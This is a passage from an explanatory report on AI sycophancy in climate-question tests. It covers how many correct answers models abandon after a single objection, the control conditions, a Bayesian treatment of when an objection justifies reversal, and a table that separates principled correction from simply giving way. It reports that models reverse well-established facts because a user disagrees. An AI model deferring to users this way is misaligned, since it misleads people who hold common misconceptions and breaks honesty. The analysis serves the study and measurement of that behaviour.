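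About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. On these estimates, a single objection overturned roughly 25% to 32% of all correct answers. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that every model "gave up on providing correct answers" after repeated prompting. This is too strong, because a fall of 35 points from 88% would still leave 53% of answers correct.

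Some correct answers would also have changed if the researchers had just asked again. When a test starts with only correct answers, a change in correctness can only be a loss. But a model that is right 88% of the time would lose at most 12% of its correct answers on average if it answered each question again in the same way. Random variation could explain some of the fall, but not most of it. A better control would be a neutral follow-up, such as "Please answer again".

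The climate report also found that five models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and 78.3% on the same questions in Swahili. On average, the models therefore answered at least 10.3% of the questions correctly in English but incorrectly in Swahili, even though translating a question is a kind of paraphrase.

### Correcting an error or giving way

An objection can be a good reason to reconsider. Suppose a model's answer has a 95% chance of being right, and users object to 60% of wrong answers but only 5% of right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right is

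(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 0.61.

The model should become less confident and check its answer, but not reverse it. If it started with a 99.9% chance of being right, as it might for a basic fact about the climate, the same objection would lower that chance only to 98.8%. A second objection from the same person adds little unless it contains a new argument or source.

A model corrects itself when it changes its answer because of a reliable document, but reversing a well-established fact because the user disagrees is deference to the user. Invented evidence is harder to classify, because a model that accepts a convincing fake study has failed to question its source but has still responded to something that would matter if it were true. Changes after simple disagreement are therefore the clearest evidence of sycophancy in the climate tests.

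Counting corrections alone can make a sycophantic model look good. In the study described by the University of Arizona, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected 100% of their errors when they got a second chance. But on true-or-false questions, a model that reversed every answer when challenged would achieve the same result. To tell the difference, a tester needs two figures:

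| Type of model | Correct answers kept after a false objection | Wrong answers corrected after a valid objection |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 100% | 0% |
| Always gives way | 0% | 100% |
| Judges each objection perfectly | 100% | 100% |

The net effect of abandoning correct answers and correcting wrong ones also depends on who is objecting. A model might be right 90% of the time, abandon 35% of its correct answers when challenged, and correct all of its errors when challenged. If a user challenged every answer, its accuracy would drop from 90% to 68.5% (0.90 × 0.65 + 0.10). Its accuracy would rise only if more than about 26% of the challenged answers were wrong (0.35/1.35). Giving way this often would therefore help experts who spot real errors and harm people who hold a common misconception.
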